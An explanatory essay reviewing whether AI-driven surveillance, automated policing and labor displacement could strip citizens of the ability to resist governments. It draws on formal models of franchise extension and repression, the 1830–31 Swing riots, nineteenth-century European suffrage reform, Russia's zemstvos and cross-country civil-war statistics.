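# How AI-enabled state capacity could remove popular resistance as a check on governments

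## The question, its terms and the argument in outline

Rulers who want to stay in office have to consider what their people might do if ignored. Citizens can vote and go to court, but they can also strike, protest, join a guerrilla group or quietly stop obeying. Political scientists and economists have long studied how far the possibility of resistance restrains governments. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether AI could remove that restraint. They worry that a state could become so good at watching and coercing people, and need their work so little, that resistance would stop being a practical option however angry people were. The question is what would then make a government heed its people.

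Elections and courts can check a government only if somebody makes the loser comply. A ruler who refuses has usually had to worry about crowds, strikes and the army. Qureshi, presenting an interview with Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, reports her view that law, elections, public pressure and the threat of strikes could all survive on paper but stop working once even the largest projects no longer needed people to carry them out.

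Habit might also keep governments answerable to their people. The essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* argues that people are about to lose their leverage, then lists reasons why this might not happen. It ranks institutional inertia as the likeliest, since the people with the jobs and the guns may not want chaos. It also calls a democracy that no longer needs its voters fragile. This seems right, because inertia gives no one a reason to restore what a determined ruler has taken away.

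A government's need for its people also constrains it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served their people tolerably well largely because they could not run without them to pay taxes, staff offices and fill the army. For comparison, it cites rentier states, which live on oil or other outside income and so have less reason to bargain with taxpayers. A government that lived on the profits of AI would be in a similar position, and could also need fewer soldiers and clerks.

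### The terms

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions across its territory by gathering information, taxing, administering and coercing. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman (2021) built a measure of it covering 1960 to 2015. They divide it into extractive, coercive and administrative capacity, and find the three strongly related. They deliberately leave out how hard society can push back and how freely a ruling elite can act without negotiating with society, which the sociologist Michael Mann called despotic power. If the definition of capacity included society's weakness, more capacity would mean less resistance by definition. Under Hanson and Sigman's definition, a very capable state can still answer to its people, so the claim that AI-enabled capacity would end popular resistance could be false.

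A grievance is a reason to rebel. *Greed and grievance in civil war* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2004) gives the examples of high inequality, a lack of political rights, and ethnic and religious divisions.

Feasibility is whether a group could start resistance and survive, given its money, recruits and hiding places and the state's strength. The idea comes from research on civil war. *Beyond greed and grievance* (Collier, Hoeffler and Rohner, 2009) proposed the feasibility hypothesis, which holds that rebellion will occur where it is financially and militarily feasible. The hypothesis does not specify the rebels' motive, which depends on which group takes the opportunity first.

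Popular resistance is collective action by people outside government to constrain or remove it. It takes three main forms.

Armed rebellion is the most expensive form of resistance. Collier and colleagues cite figures showing that the Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in northeastern Sri Lanka, spent an estimated $200 million to $350 million a year. That was between 20% and 34% of the economic output of the region they held. Britain's Conservative Party, then in opposition and unusually well funded, spent about $50 million, or about 0.002% of national output. Collier and colleagues conclude that rebellion is not a natural extension of political protest, because it needs resources on a wholly different scale.

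An unarmed campaign is a sustained mass movement that seeks large political change through protest, strikes and noncooperation. The White Paper protests in China in November 2022 are a small, recent example of unarmed protest. People in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to oppose the government's covid lockdowns, and some also made political demands. On December 7 the government announced its broadest easing of covid restrictions since the pandemic began. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) note in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that economic and administrative strain was also mounting, so the protests alone do not explain the easing, and that the authorities later detained or pressured some protesters.

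Withdrawal of labor means refusing to do work that others depend on. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* points out that about 80% of the French economy is services, yet strikers in the remaining 20% can paralyze the country. Defection is when soldiers, police or officials refuse a ruler's orders or change sides, and it often decides whether other forms of resistance succeed.

Collier and colleagues developed their idea of feasibility for rebel armies, and it does not apply directly to crowds and strikers. An army needs cash and safe havens, whereas a crowd needs numbers, a way to coordinate and police who hesitate to use force, and a strike needs workers who would be missed. Collier and colleagues also observe that armed rebellion is already infeasible in most states because the government effectively controls its whole territory. AI can do little to make armed rebellion less feasible for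 people in those states, but it could take away their ability to march and to strike.

### The argument

The case that AI could end popular resistance as a check on government has four premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. The possibility of resistance restrains rulers.
2. Whether resistance occurs and succeeds depends more on feasibility than on grievance.
3. AI lowers feasibility by finding organizers, by replacing soldiers and police who might refuse orders, and by making workers dispensable.
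4. So governments could ignore the public and become entrenched, meaning very hard to remove by any means.

The claim about feasibility and grievance matters only if AI makes resistance harder without making it impossible. If resistance were impossible, no amount of anger would enable it. But if it is only harder, the anger that surveillance and automated control cause could offset the added difficulty, provided that anger strongly affects whether people resist. Anastasopoulos and Lian think something like this happened in China. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' covid health codes red to stop them from traveling to a protest. They think abuses of this kind fed the anger that broke out later that year.

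A ruler who is safe from the public may still fall to generals, party rivals or a foreign army. The conclusion that AI would entrench rulers therefore needs the further assumption that AI weakens those threats too. Kulveit and colleagues supply part of it by arguing that AI officials would not build power bases of their own or defy orders out of conviction, though this depends heavily on the ruler really controlling them. Even where elites can still remove a ruler, nothing obliges them to do it on the public's behalf, so a government could be free to ignore its people without being secure.

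### Three channels

The first way AI could make resistance less feasible is by finding organizers. Watching a population used to take many informants, officers and analysts, and how much they could read limited how much a state could know. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labor of surveillance, and notes that the output of surveillance feeds predictive policing. This allows preventive repression, in which a state moves against opponents before they act.

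AI could also replace the people who carry out repression. Kulveit and colleagues identify two ways that human security forces restrain a government. If it does too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits them, they may overthrow it or stand by while others do. Individual soldiers or whole units can also refuse particular orders. Machines that did the same work would weaken both restraints.

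Labor displacement, the replacement of human work by machines, is the remaining channel. Strikes work by imposing losses, and they impose few if machines keep the trucks moving. New jobs would not necessarily restore workers' leverage. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* considers an economy in which displaced workers all find jobs as fitness instructors, personal chefs and podcasters, and concludes that nothing would happen if they all stopped work.

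That essay also offers a rough formula for when a group has a say in how its state is run:

Power ⇔ (Violence ∨ Work) ∧ Coordination

Under this formula, a group has power if and only if it can coordinate and can also either fight or stop working. The author does not present this as a full theory of politics (priests, for one, do not fit), but it shows how the channels combine. Surveillance undermines coordination, which the formula always requires, so good enough surveillance would remove a group's power by itself. The author uses this to explain why Soviet citizens lacked power even though they were literate and economically vital, since the state watched and censored every means of communication. Automated force and labor displacement each remove only one of the two alternatives, fighting or stopping work, so both would have to go a long way before people who could still organize had no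 leverage left.

### Who argues this, and who doubts it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could erode human influence over states, economies and cultures gradually, without a sudden seizure of power. Researchers who study AI-enabled coups worry about a faster route, in which a small group takes over a state because machines do what soldiers and officials might have refused to do. The forum essay *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* describes the same three channels and argues that they threaten democracy more deeply than deepfakes and disinformation do. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* adds that AI companions and AI-generated content could weaken the unions, congregations and clubs through which people organize.

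Among the doubters, Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that any system for predicting dissent must either flag many harmless people or miss real opponents, and that better AI will not remove this trade-off. In *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a commentary for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out that recorded protest in China has kept rising under intense surveillance. They think AI does help governments that are still becoming autocratic, however. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) contends that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because machines can only simulate loyalty and the citizens they make redundant will be disaffected.

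Most of this skepticism concerns surveillance. Even if Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that no state will ever reliably pick out unknown dissidents from a population of millions, a government with automated police could let a crowd gather and then disperse it. By their account, Iran's street cameras failed to keep millions of people at home in January 2026, and the regime survived by extreme violence that may have killed more than thirty thousand people. The regime needed people willing to shoot, and whether a future government would need them does not depend on how well it can identify dissidents in advance.

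### Present systems and far more capable ones

Governments already use AI to watch people. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* cites a 2019 count by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, which found AI surveillance technology in use in at least 75 of 176 countries. In Xinjiang, in western China, the authorities combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population. Carrozza and colleagues count Xinjiang among the places where digital control works as its builders intended, but stress that this control relies on a dense network of neighborhood committees, local officials and police stations. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, present systems are good at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects, filtering predictable content and sorting leads for human reviewers.

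The other two channels, military control and labor, are mostly future possibilities. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* calls military control the most speculative of the three. It points to the US Defense Department's Replicator program, which set out to field thousands of autonomous systems, but adds that such forces would still need supply chains, maintenance and organization, and therefore people who could refuse to take part. It also concedes that heavy investment in AI does not show that workers have become economically irrelevant.

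The strong form of the argument is about systems far more capable than today's surveillance cameras. Kulveit and colleagues write that a state with "sufficiently advanced" AI might predict unrest and suppress it before it put any real pressure on the government. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* imagines an intelligence analyst of superhuman ability assigned to every person. Evidence about today's cameras is only indirectly relevant to such a state. It can show the direction of the effect on popular resistance and what limits it, but not how large the effect would become.

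### What could test each premise

Formal models of when a ruler should give way bear on whether the threat of revolt restrains rulers, as does the history of political reform, which shows whether rulers did give way. Cross-country statistics on civil war and data on unarmed uprisings help weigh feasibility against grievance as causes of revolt. Civil wars and unarmed uprisings need separate treatment because a rebel army and a crowd depend on very different things.

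Testing the claim that AI makes popular resistance less feasible requires several kinds of evidence. Natural and field experiments can isolate the effect of surveillance on protest. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024) describes a study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* which suggests that fewer people protest after public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance technology. Observed deployments show what happens outside such studies. For automated force, the nearest evidence is the record of when human soldiers and police have obeyed orders or defected. For labor displacement, it is research on how work and income affect revolt.

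The labor channel is still hard to test. Countries became less authoritarian as employment moved into services, whereas one might expect the opposite if dependence on workers protects democracy. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* replies that the material part of the economy stayed just as vital as it shrank, so truck drivers and dockers continued to protect everyone else. Its author is uneasy with this reply because democracies could look healthy until machines replaced the last essential workers, which makes it hard to falsify.

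The last premise, entrenchment, is even harder to assess. No government has yet been able to do without its people's labor, taxes and soldiers all at once, so the premise rests on scenarios and expert judgment.

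## Formal models and historical tests of whether the threat of revolt wins concessions

During the nineteenth century, the wealthy men who governed Britain gave the vote in stages to much poorer people, who then taxed them more heavily. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elite agreed to this because it feared revolution. The premise that the possibility of resistance restrains rulers depends a good deal on whether this explanation is right. If elites shared power mostly for other reasons, citizens would lose less than feared if AI took away their ability to revolt.

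### Why rulers extend the vote instead of paying people off

Acemoglu and Robinson's model has two groups, a rich elite that starts with all the political power and a poorer majority. The majority can overthrow the elite and take over the country's capital, but a revolt destroys part of that capital. Write θ for the elite's share of income and μ for the share of total income that would survive a revolt. Citizens have 1 − θ now and would have μ afterward, so they gain from revolt when

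μ > 1 − θ, which is the same as θ > 1 − μ.

Under the revolution constraint, citizens gain from a revolt when the elite's share of income exceeds the share that the revolt would destroy. Suppose total income is 100, with 60 going to citizens and 40 to the elite, and a revolt would destroy 25. The elite's 40 exceeds the 25 destroyed, so citizens would end up with 75 instead of 60.

An elite in this position would rather hand out money than give up power, but Acemoglu and Robinson's main point is that people might not believe the offer. They assume that conditions favor revolt only some of the time, with probability q, perhaps because the poor are rarely organized. The rest of the time a revolt would destroy everything, so nobody would start one and the elite would have no reason to keep paying. Suppose the elite can raise citizens' income to 80 at most, because heavier taxes would drive production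 out of the taxable economy. If the threat arises one year in ten (q = 0.1), citizens can expect about 62 a year over the long run. Revolt would bring them 75, so they revolt. The elite can prevent this by giving them the vote. Citizens then set taxes every year and get 80 each time, and the elite keeps 20 instead of losing everything.

This leads to an odd prediction. If the threat arises nine years in ten, transfers average 78, which beats revolt, and the elite can hold on to power. So a population that is always dangerous gets welfare payments, and one that is only occasionally dangerous gets the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state while a Prussian oligarchy went on governing. (They posted a correction to the paper in 2018, but the revolution constraint itself is only arithmetic.)

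The model also assumes that the elite can never take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this by saying that people are hard to exclude once they have voting rights and political parties. That seems reasonable for Victorian Britain, but voters are hard to exclude largely because they might resist. If AI made resistance futile, the vote would be no more secure than the promises it replaced.

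### When a revolt can fail

In the original model every revolt succeeds, so feasibility matters only through how much a revolt destroys and how often the chance comes. Real rebels often lose. Once failure is possible, citizens have to compare a gamble with what they already have, and revolt pays if the chance of success is above

(income now − income after failure) ÷ (income after success − income after failure).

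The citizens in the example have 60 and would have 75 after a successful revolt. If a failed revolt would leave them with 50, they stand to gain 15 or lose 10, so revolting is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 40%. The table shows how automation might change this. The numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | Citizens' income now | After success | After failure | Revolt pays above |
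|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 60 | 75 | 50 | 40% |
| Automation cuts the citizens' share | 20 | 75 | 10 | about 15% |
| The same, but revolt also wrecks the AI systems | 20 | 30 | 10 | 50% |

Labor displacement by itself makes people more willing to revolt, because they have far more to gain. The last row shows one way this could reverse. An AI-run economy may be hard to capture in working order, and rebels who had to destroy the data centers to win would gain little. Harsher punishment also raises the chance of success people need before they revolt. If failure left displaced citizens with nothing instead of 10, that chance would rise from 15% to about 27%.

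The same arithmetic gives the size of the concession a ruler has to make. If displaced citizens have an even chance of winning the intact economy, revolt is worth 42.5 to them on average, so a ruler must more than double their income of 20 to prevent it. If surveillance and automated police cut the chance to 5%, revolt is worth about 13, which is less than they already have, so the ruler doesn't need to offer anything. The citizens' grievance and the prize are the same in both cases, so the difference in what they get is due entirely to the feasibility of revolt.

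A ruler can also spend money on making revolt fail. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, add this option to the model, along with a chance that revolt fails. In their version an elite that faces a serious threat prefers reform to repression only if

cost of repression > yearly loss from democracy ÷ (1 − β),

where β is the weight the elite gives to next year relative to this one. The right-hand side is everything the elite would lose by sharing power, added up over all future years. The later book by Acemoglu and Robinson likewise makes democracy depend on repression being costly enough.

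AI could push both sides of this inequality toward repression. Automated surveillance and policing would lower the cost on the left. Labor displacement would raise the loss on the right, since an elite that collects 80% of income has more to lose from voters than one that collects 40%. So the elite may be most motivated to crush a revolt when people have the strongest motive to start one. This could happen even if revolt remains possible, as long as the cost of suppressing it is low enough.

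### Hidden preferences and sudden cascades

Acemoglu and Robinson treat the poor as a single player. They argue that nobody would free-ride, because the winners could deny the spoils to anyone who stayed home, and they set aside the possibility that each person waits for others to move first. The economist Timur Kuran centered his 1989 theory of revolution on that possibility. In his account, which Aidt and Franck summarize in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), people hide their willingness to revolt while they think few others would join them. A trivial event can make the crowd look slightly bigger, which brings out a few more people, whose presence brings out others.

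Suppose ten people all dislike their government. One will protest alone, another will join once one person is out, a third once two are out, and so on up to the ninth. The tenth will never join. When the first person protests, eight others soon follow. Now suppose the second person is slightly more timid and waits for two protesters instead of one. Nobody follows the first protester, and the government looks secure. The two groups are almost equally angry, and nobody could tell them apart in advance.

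Kuran's theory implies that a quiet country may not be stable. It also complicates the link between threat and concession, because rulers can respond only to threats they notice. Aidt and Franck argue that widespread rioting influences an elite for this reason, since it shows that people have temporarily overcome the difficulty of acting together.

Cascades depend on protest becoming safer as the crowd grows, which happens when police can arrest a hundred people but not a hundred thousand. If cameras identified every marcher for later punishment, people who joined late would have nearly as much to fear as the first, and the cascade could stall. An AI system that inferred private opinions from people's messages would also hinder cascades, because the ruler would know how many people were ready to revolt while those people still thought they were alone.

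### Repression before anyone protests

Surveillance can do its work before a crowd exists. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, built a model of that early stage. A government chooses how much effort r to put into preventive repression. At the same time an opposition group chooses how much effort e to put into organizing. S(r) is the chance that the government stops the group from organizing at all, and G(e) is the chance that the group, if it does organize, brings the government down. The government therefore falls with probability

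(1 − S(r)) × G(e).

Resistance and repression both take effort, and better technology makes both easier. Mobile phones, for example, help activists talk to each other and help the police find them.

The results come from how each side reacts to the other. The government represses more when it expects more organizing. The opposition organizes less when it expects more repression, because its work is more likely to fail. Better technology makes both repression and organizing easier, which gives the government two reasons to repress more. The opposition has a reason to organize more, because organizing is easier, but also a reason to organize less, because it expects more repression. Repression therefore always rises with technology, and so does the chance that the government stops its opponents before they organize.

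The government's chance of falling can still move either way. Suppose better technology lets the government stop a group from organizing 80% of the time, up from 50%, but doubles an organized group's chance of victory from 20% to 40%. The government's chance of falling then drops from 10% to 8%. If the organized group's chance of victory instead tripled to 60%, the government's chance of falling would rise to 12%.

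The model's predictions are clearer when a technology helps only one side. Dragu and Lupu suggest that facial recognition may help only the government, since opposition groups have little use for it. In the model, such technology increases repression and discourages organizing, so it always makes the government safer. If a technology helps only the opposition, repression still increases, but the government ends up worse off and would ban the technology if it could. The argument that AI will end popular resistance therefore depends on AI being mostly the kind of technology that helps only the government. Organizers can also use AI to translate, plan and write, and the model makes no general prediction about the outcome when both sides use it.

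Dragu and Lupu's model leaves out anger at repression. The opposition values the government's fall equally whatever the government does, and repression never creates new opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian think the misuse of health codes in China did create them. If repression has this effect, more of it could lead to more organizing, and even a one-sided technology could make a government less safe. The model also leaves out concessions, since the government can only choose whether to repress.

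Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) points out that most writing on human rights concentrates on killings and torture, which governments tend to use against people who have already mobilized. If a government prevents people from mobilizing, violence may fall only because nobody managed to protest. Studies of protests that occurred will miss this effect.

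Prevention also changes the bargain in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, because it makes serious threats of revolt rarer. In that model, when such threats are rare, citizens doubt that the elite's payments will last, so the elite has to extend the vote. A state that prevented most revolts but not all might therefore have to concede more when one did threaten it. That pressure would disappear if the state could prevent every serious threat.

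### The Swing riots and Britain's Reform Act of 1832

Acemoglu and Robinson support their theory with examples from British history. When the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced electoral reform in 1831, he told Parliament that "the Principal of my reform is to prevent the necessity of revolution". In the 1850s, after agitation for working-class votes had died down, the House of Commons saw no need for more reform and resisted several attempts at it. It changed its mind in 1867, after a recession and riots in London's Hyde Park. The timing fits the theory, but speeches like Grey's are weak evidence for it, because a politician who wanted reform for some other reason would also have found it useful to warn of revolution.

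Aidt and Franck tested the theory quantitatively. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, landless farm laborers in the English countryside burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money and food from farmers and parsons. They signed threatening letters with the name of a mythical avenger, Captain Swing. One general election took place just before most of these riots and another just after. The second was in effect a referendum on reform, because Grey had called it after his reform bill passed the Commons by 302 votes to 301. Grey's party, the Whigs, and a few Radicals supported the bill, and nearly all Tories opposed it.

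At most 3% of the English could vote, and the rioters were not among them. The typical constituency was a small market town surrounded by farmland, so some voters saw a lot of rioting and others saw none. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots, counted those within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies, and compared the counts with the share of seats reformers won there in 1831. They adjusted for earlier election results, the local economy and the power of local patrons.

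Each additional riot nearby was associated with a share of reformers elected about 0.47 percentage points higher. The share was about 5.2 points higher in constituencies in the top quarter for riots (at least 12) than in those in the bottom quarter (at most one). Aidt and Franck estimate that the riots raised the average share from 42.9% to 48.1%, while the actual share in 1831 was 56.6%. They attribute about half of the increase to the riots, but these figures imply closer to two-fifths.

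Two checks support the result. The riots do not predict the outcome of the 1830 election, which suggests that they did not simply break out in places that already favored reform. Riots 50 to 75 kilometers away had no clear effect, so the effect apparently came from seeing the violence at first hand.

Aidt and Franck also used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affected where riots happened but had no other connection with the vote. They chose each constituency's walking time from Sevenoaks in Kent, because the riots began there and spread along the roads. This method and another that matched similar constituencies gave effects two to five times as large, enough to account for the whole swing to the reformers.

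The larger estimates are disputed. Saiegh (2024) reanalyzed the study in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* and concluded that the two sets of estimates differ because Aidt and Franck ignored how the effect of riots varied by place and with the number of riots. In Saiegh's view, the historical evidence does not support the claims that the riots played a major part in passing the bill or that fear of revolution moved the voters. The smaller estimate and the check against the 1830 election do not depend on the instrument, so the riots probably did win the reformers some seats. The reason is much less certain, because election returns do not show why people voted as they did.

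The laborers who rioted gained little. Troops put down the riots with the approval of both parties. The Reform Act roughly doubled the electorate, from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, but its property requirement still excluded farm laborers. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters may have hoped a limited reform would separate radical leaders from the poor. If so, the threat of revolt won a concession, but the elite gave it to the people it needed as allies against the rioters.

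### Revolutions abroad and the vote in Europe

One election in one country is limited evidence for a general claim. Aidt and Jensen looked at Europe from 1820 to 1938. Because the same conditions can cause both unrest and reform within a country, they measured the threat of revolt by revolutions in other countries, on the theory that news of a successful uprising encourages opponents at home and frightens the government. In March 1848, for example, the Danish king could follow the revolution's advance across central Europe almost day by day, and he made hasty concessions to a crowd outside his palace, including extending the vote to more people.

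They recorded 42 revolutionary events and based their main analysis on the 16 largest, in some versions giving more weight to events in countries that were nearby or spoke a related language. They tested what predicted the share of men with the vote in 12 Western European countries and the year of a reform in a broader group of 21 countries. One extra revolution abroad was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75% higher odds of a suffrage reform. For a country with a 4% chance of reform in a given year, that would mean a chance of about 7%. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that threats of revolution also triggered reform in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007.

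These results are harder to dismiss as a local accident than those from 1831, but news of a revolution spreads ideas as well as fear. A liberal minister inspired by events in Paris would extend the vote just as a frightened one would. Aidt and Jensen control for influences including income, education, war and the spread of Enlightenment ideas, and they calculate that unmeasured influences would have to be at least 2.5 times as strong as the measured ones to explain the whole result. This makes pure coincidence unlikely, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from fear.

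The two-point effect may also not hold in the future. In Aidt and Jensen's model, a scare leads to reform where repression is expensive and to repression where it is cheap. Their estimate describes governments with nineteenth- and early twentieth-century police forces. A government that can repress far more cheaply could respond to the same news by arresting people instead of reforming.

### Russia's Great Reforms

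In Russia, peasants had less power in local assemblies where they had rebelled more. After Russia lost the Crimean War, Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs in 1861, and in 1864 he set up the zemstvo, an elected district assembly that could levy taxes and pay for schools and health care. The law fixed how many seats in each assembly went to peasants, landowners and urban property owners, and the peasants' share varied widely between districts. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) compares that share in 365 districts with how often peasants there rebelled between 1851 and 1863.

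In a simple comparison, the peasants' share of assembly seats is about one percentage point lower in a fairly restive district (the 75th percentile of unrest) than in a fairly calm one (the 25th). Dower and colleagues think this understates the effect, because their record of unrest comes from an incomplete Soviet-era chronicle. They therefore used the share of serfs in each district to predict unrest, since serfs rebelled more than other peasants. On this estimate, the peasants' share falls from 48.3%, just short of a majority, in the calm district to 38.5% in the restive one.

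The jump from one point to ten warrants some caution, like the gap that Saiegh criticized in the British study. Districts with many serfs also had many serf owners, who may have gained extra seats through influence at court whether or not their peasants rebelled. Dower and colleagues adjust for population, soil and distance from Moscow, and they get broadly similar results with a second instrument, the mix of religions in a district. The direction of the effect therefore looks fairly secure, but its size is less certain.

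Most theories of reform predict that people who organize easily get more representation, the opposite of the Russian pattern. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory does predict that pattern, because a population that is always threatening can rely on payments and doesn't need seats. But Dower and colleagues also tested this mechanism, using the growth of rural schools. If the theory were right, unrest should have helped peasants most in districts without a zemstvo, where they had no assembly and the constant threat was their only means of getting anything. Instead, unrest had a more negative relationship with new schools in those districts.

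Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that democracy does not uniformly reduce after-tax inequality, which is another reason to doubt this part of the theory. If the vote often fails to bring redistribution, it is a weaker guarantee than it is in the model.

A simpler explanation for Russia may be that officials wanted people they trusted to run the districts most prone to unrest. In Solikamskii, one of the most turbulent districts, they gave the landed gentry more seats than there were eligible nobles. In two peaceful districts of Kazan province, which had about as many nobles, they let the peasants dominate.

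Fear of revolt still helped bring about the reforms, as Dower and colleagues recount, and in 1856 Alexander argued for abolishing serfdom before the serfs did so themselves. The threat apparently led the government to reform the country as a whole, but also gave it a reason to keep power from the peasants it feared most. Something similar happened in England, where the rioting laborers got no vote. The possibility of revolt can therefore restrain a government without doing much for the people who rebel.

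### Soldiers and educated workers

Elites may have extended the vote because they needed people rather than because they feared them. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of the literature on automation and democracy, finds it unlikely that fear of removal was the driving force behind modern democracy. It gives more weight to economic development and growing equality, the need for mass armies, and the rising value of educated workers.

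The review's case against fear of revolt as a cause of democratization is its weakest part. It rests mainly on evidence that countries with heavily armed citizens are no more likely to be democratic, and on examples such as Libya, where people owned 15.5 guns per 100 inhabitants in 2007 and still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Qaddafi. But private gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat of revolt. The Swing rioters frightened property owners mostly with fire, and strikers need no weapons. The review does not discuss the statistical studies by Aidt and his coauthors, which measure the threat more directly. It also concentrates on transitions that leaders began or assisted, which leaves out revolutions, the clearest cases of people removing a government. Von Knebel does acknowledge the reply that citizens need not be able to win, as long as suppressing them would harm the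 government.

The argument that leaders extended the vote to raise armies is stronger. Most universal suffrage laws in Europe came around major wars, and von Knebel cites research finding that leaders could raise large armies more easily when they extended political rights to the men they called up. Wars also required higher taxes, and taxpayers wanted a say in return. Aidt and Jensen also find some evidence that war led to suffrage reform. The theory fits Britain's nineteenth-century reforms less well, because Britain did not conscript a mass army until 1916.

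The effects of war and revolt are also hard to separate. Russia's defeat in Crimea led to both peasant unrest and reform. Germany became a democracy in 1919 after the collapse of its armies had set off a revolution, so the case could support either theory. A government that arms and trains millions of its people also gives them a new way to threaten it, since soldiers can refuse orders or change sides.

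According to the theory about educated workers, industrial economies came to need such workers in the late nineteenth century, which gave workers more bargaining power and made universal schooling attractive to people in power. As von Knebel admits, the benefits took decades to arrive and were spread across the whole economy, so a single factory owner had little reason to support either schools or votes. The theory is better at explaining why a country with educated workers might prosper than why a particular elite would make concessions in a particular year.

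The argument about AI depends less than one might expect on which of these accounts is right. If von Knebel is right, people gained political rights partly because states could not fight or produce without their cooperation. Refusing that cooperation is a form of popular resistance, even if nobody riots. Automation would remove the need for their cooperation, and von Knebel expects the exchange of votes for military service to become obsolete as machines take over the fighting. The review allows that fear could still have some influence if autonomous weapons spread to groups outside the state, because governments might then still want to appease their citizens. That check on governments would depend on many people having very dangerous weapons.

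## Cross-country statistics on civil war: feasibility against grievance

Civil wars killed at least 16 million people between 1945 and 1999, about five times as many as wars between states. The claim that resistance depends more on feasibility than on grievance comes largely from research on where these wars broke out. Researchers list the civil wars of several decades, record the characteristics of every country beforehand, and look for those that made war more likely. If grievance drives rebellion, wars should be most common under harsh and unequal governments, whereas if feasibility matters more, they should be most common wherever a small armed group can survive.

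### Which countries had civil wars

In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), Fearon and Laitin identified 127 civil wars in 161 countries. They counted a conflict as a civil war if it was fought between the state and an organized group and killed at least 1,000 people, including at least 100 on each side. They treated each country in each year as a separate observation, and a war began in about 2% of the 6,610 observations.

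They measured grievance by the lack of democracy and civil liberties, income inequality, and discrimination against minority languages and religions. None of these predicted civil war well among countries with similar incomes. The inequality data were poor and covered only 108 countries, so they claim only that inequality has no powerful relationship with war. Ethnically diverse countries had more wars, but they also tended to be poor, and the link disappeared among countries with similar incomes.

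Income strongly predicted civil war. Each $1,000 less in income per head went with 41% higher odds, on average, of a war starting in a given year. Odds are the chance of war divided by the chance of peace, so a 2% chance of war would rise to about 2.8%. Over a decade, the chance of civil war was 18% for a country at the tenth percentile of income, 11% for one in the middle, and 1% for one at the ninetieth percentile.

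Several other findings pointed to weak government. The odds of war were about five times higher in a state's first two years of independence and 67% higher after recent political upheaval. Regimes that mixed democracy with autocracy had 68% higher odds than full autocracies, even though people presumably had more to resent under autocracy. Fearon and Laitin suspect that mixed regimes are often too poor or divided to crush a rebel group early.

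They apply the same reasoning to the end of the European empires. Before the Second World War, a few imperial states ruled very diverse populations with fairly little active rebellion. Colonial oppression did not suddenly get worse after 1945, but the war had drained the imperial powers, and the new United Nations system supported independence movements. Nationalist ideas were also spreading, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of feasibility.

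### How a few hundred rebels survive

Most of these wars were insurgencies, meaning guerrilla wars fought by small, lightly armed bands, usually from rural bases. Insurgents start out far weaker than the government. Fearon and Laitin argue that rebels survive because the state doesn't know who they are or where to find them. With that information, they argue, even a poor army could destroy or capture the rebels fairly easily.

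They also estimate that 500 to 2,000 active guerrillas can keep a long and destructive war going, so the average level of anger in a country may matter little. Almost any country of several million people contains 2,000 who are angry enough to fight, and the difficult part for them is surviving.

Rebels can hide in mountains, but they also need local people not to report them. Fearon and Laitin think the villagers' sympathy helps but isn't necessary, as long as the rebels know more than the government about what goes on in each village. The rebels can then work out who informed on them and take revenge. Informing anonymously is easier in a city, which is one reason insurgents prefer the countryside.

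Rebels are safer when the government cannot tell them from villagers. Such a government also often attacks both, which creates new grievances and drives villagers to join the rebels. Targeting only the rebels is difficult even for rich, well-equipped armies, as the United States found in Vietnam and the Soviet Union found in Afghanistan. Some poorer governments hardly try, and in effect pay their soldiers by letting them loot.

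Low income could favor insurgency for three reasons. Poor states tend to have weaker police, armies and administrations. Their countryside has fewer roads and officials. Their young men give up less by becoming guerrillas. Fearon and Laitin favor the first two explanations, because the share of young men and the rate of secondary schooling for boys predicted war less well than income did. They acknowledge that this evidence isn't conclusive.

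### From greed to feasibility

Collier and Hoeffler's 2004 article presented the question as a contest between two motives, greed and grievance. Its main evidence for greed was that countries heavily dependent on raw material exports had more civil wars. The estimated risk was 1% for a country with no such exports and 22% for one where they equalled a third of national output. Collier and Hoeffler attributed this to rebels' opportunity to extort money from producers.

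Nathan (2005), in *The Frightful Inadequacy of Most of the Statistics*, objected that Collier and Hoeffler had inferred the behavior of rebels from export figures without studying any rebels. Rebels with a sincere cause also need money, and may turn to extortion after the war has begun. The political scientist Michael Ross, whom Nathan cites, studied seven gem-producing countries that had civil wars in the 1990s and found that in most of them the gem trade became important only long after the fighting started.

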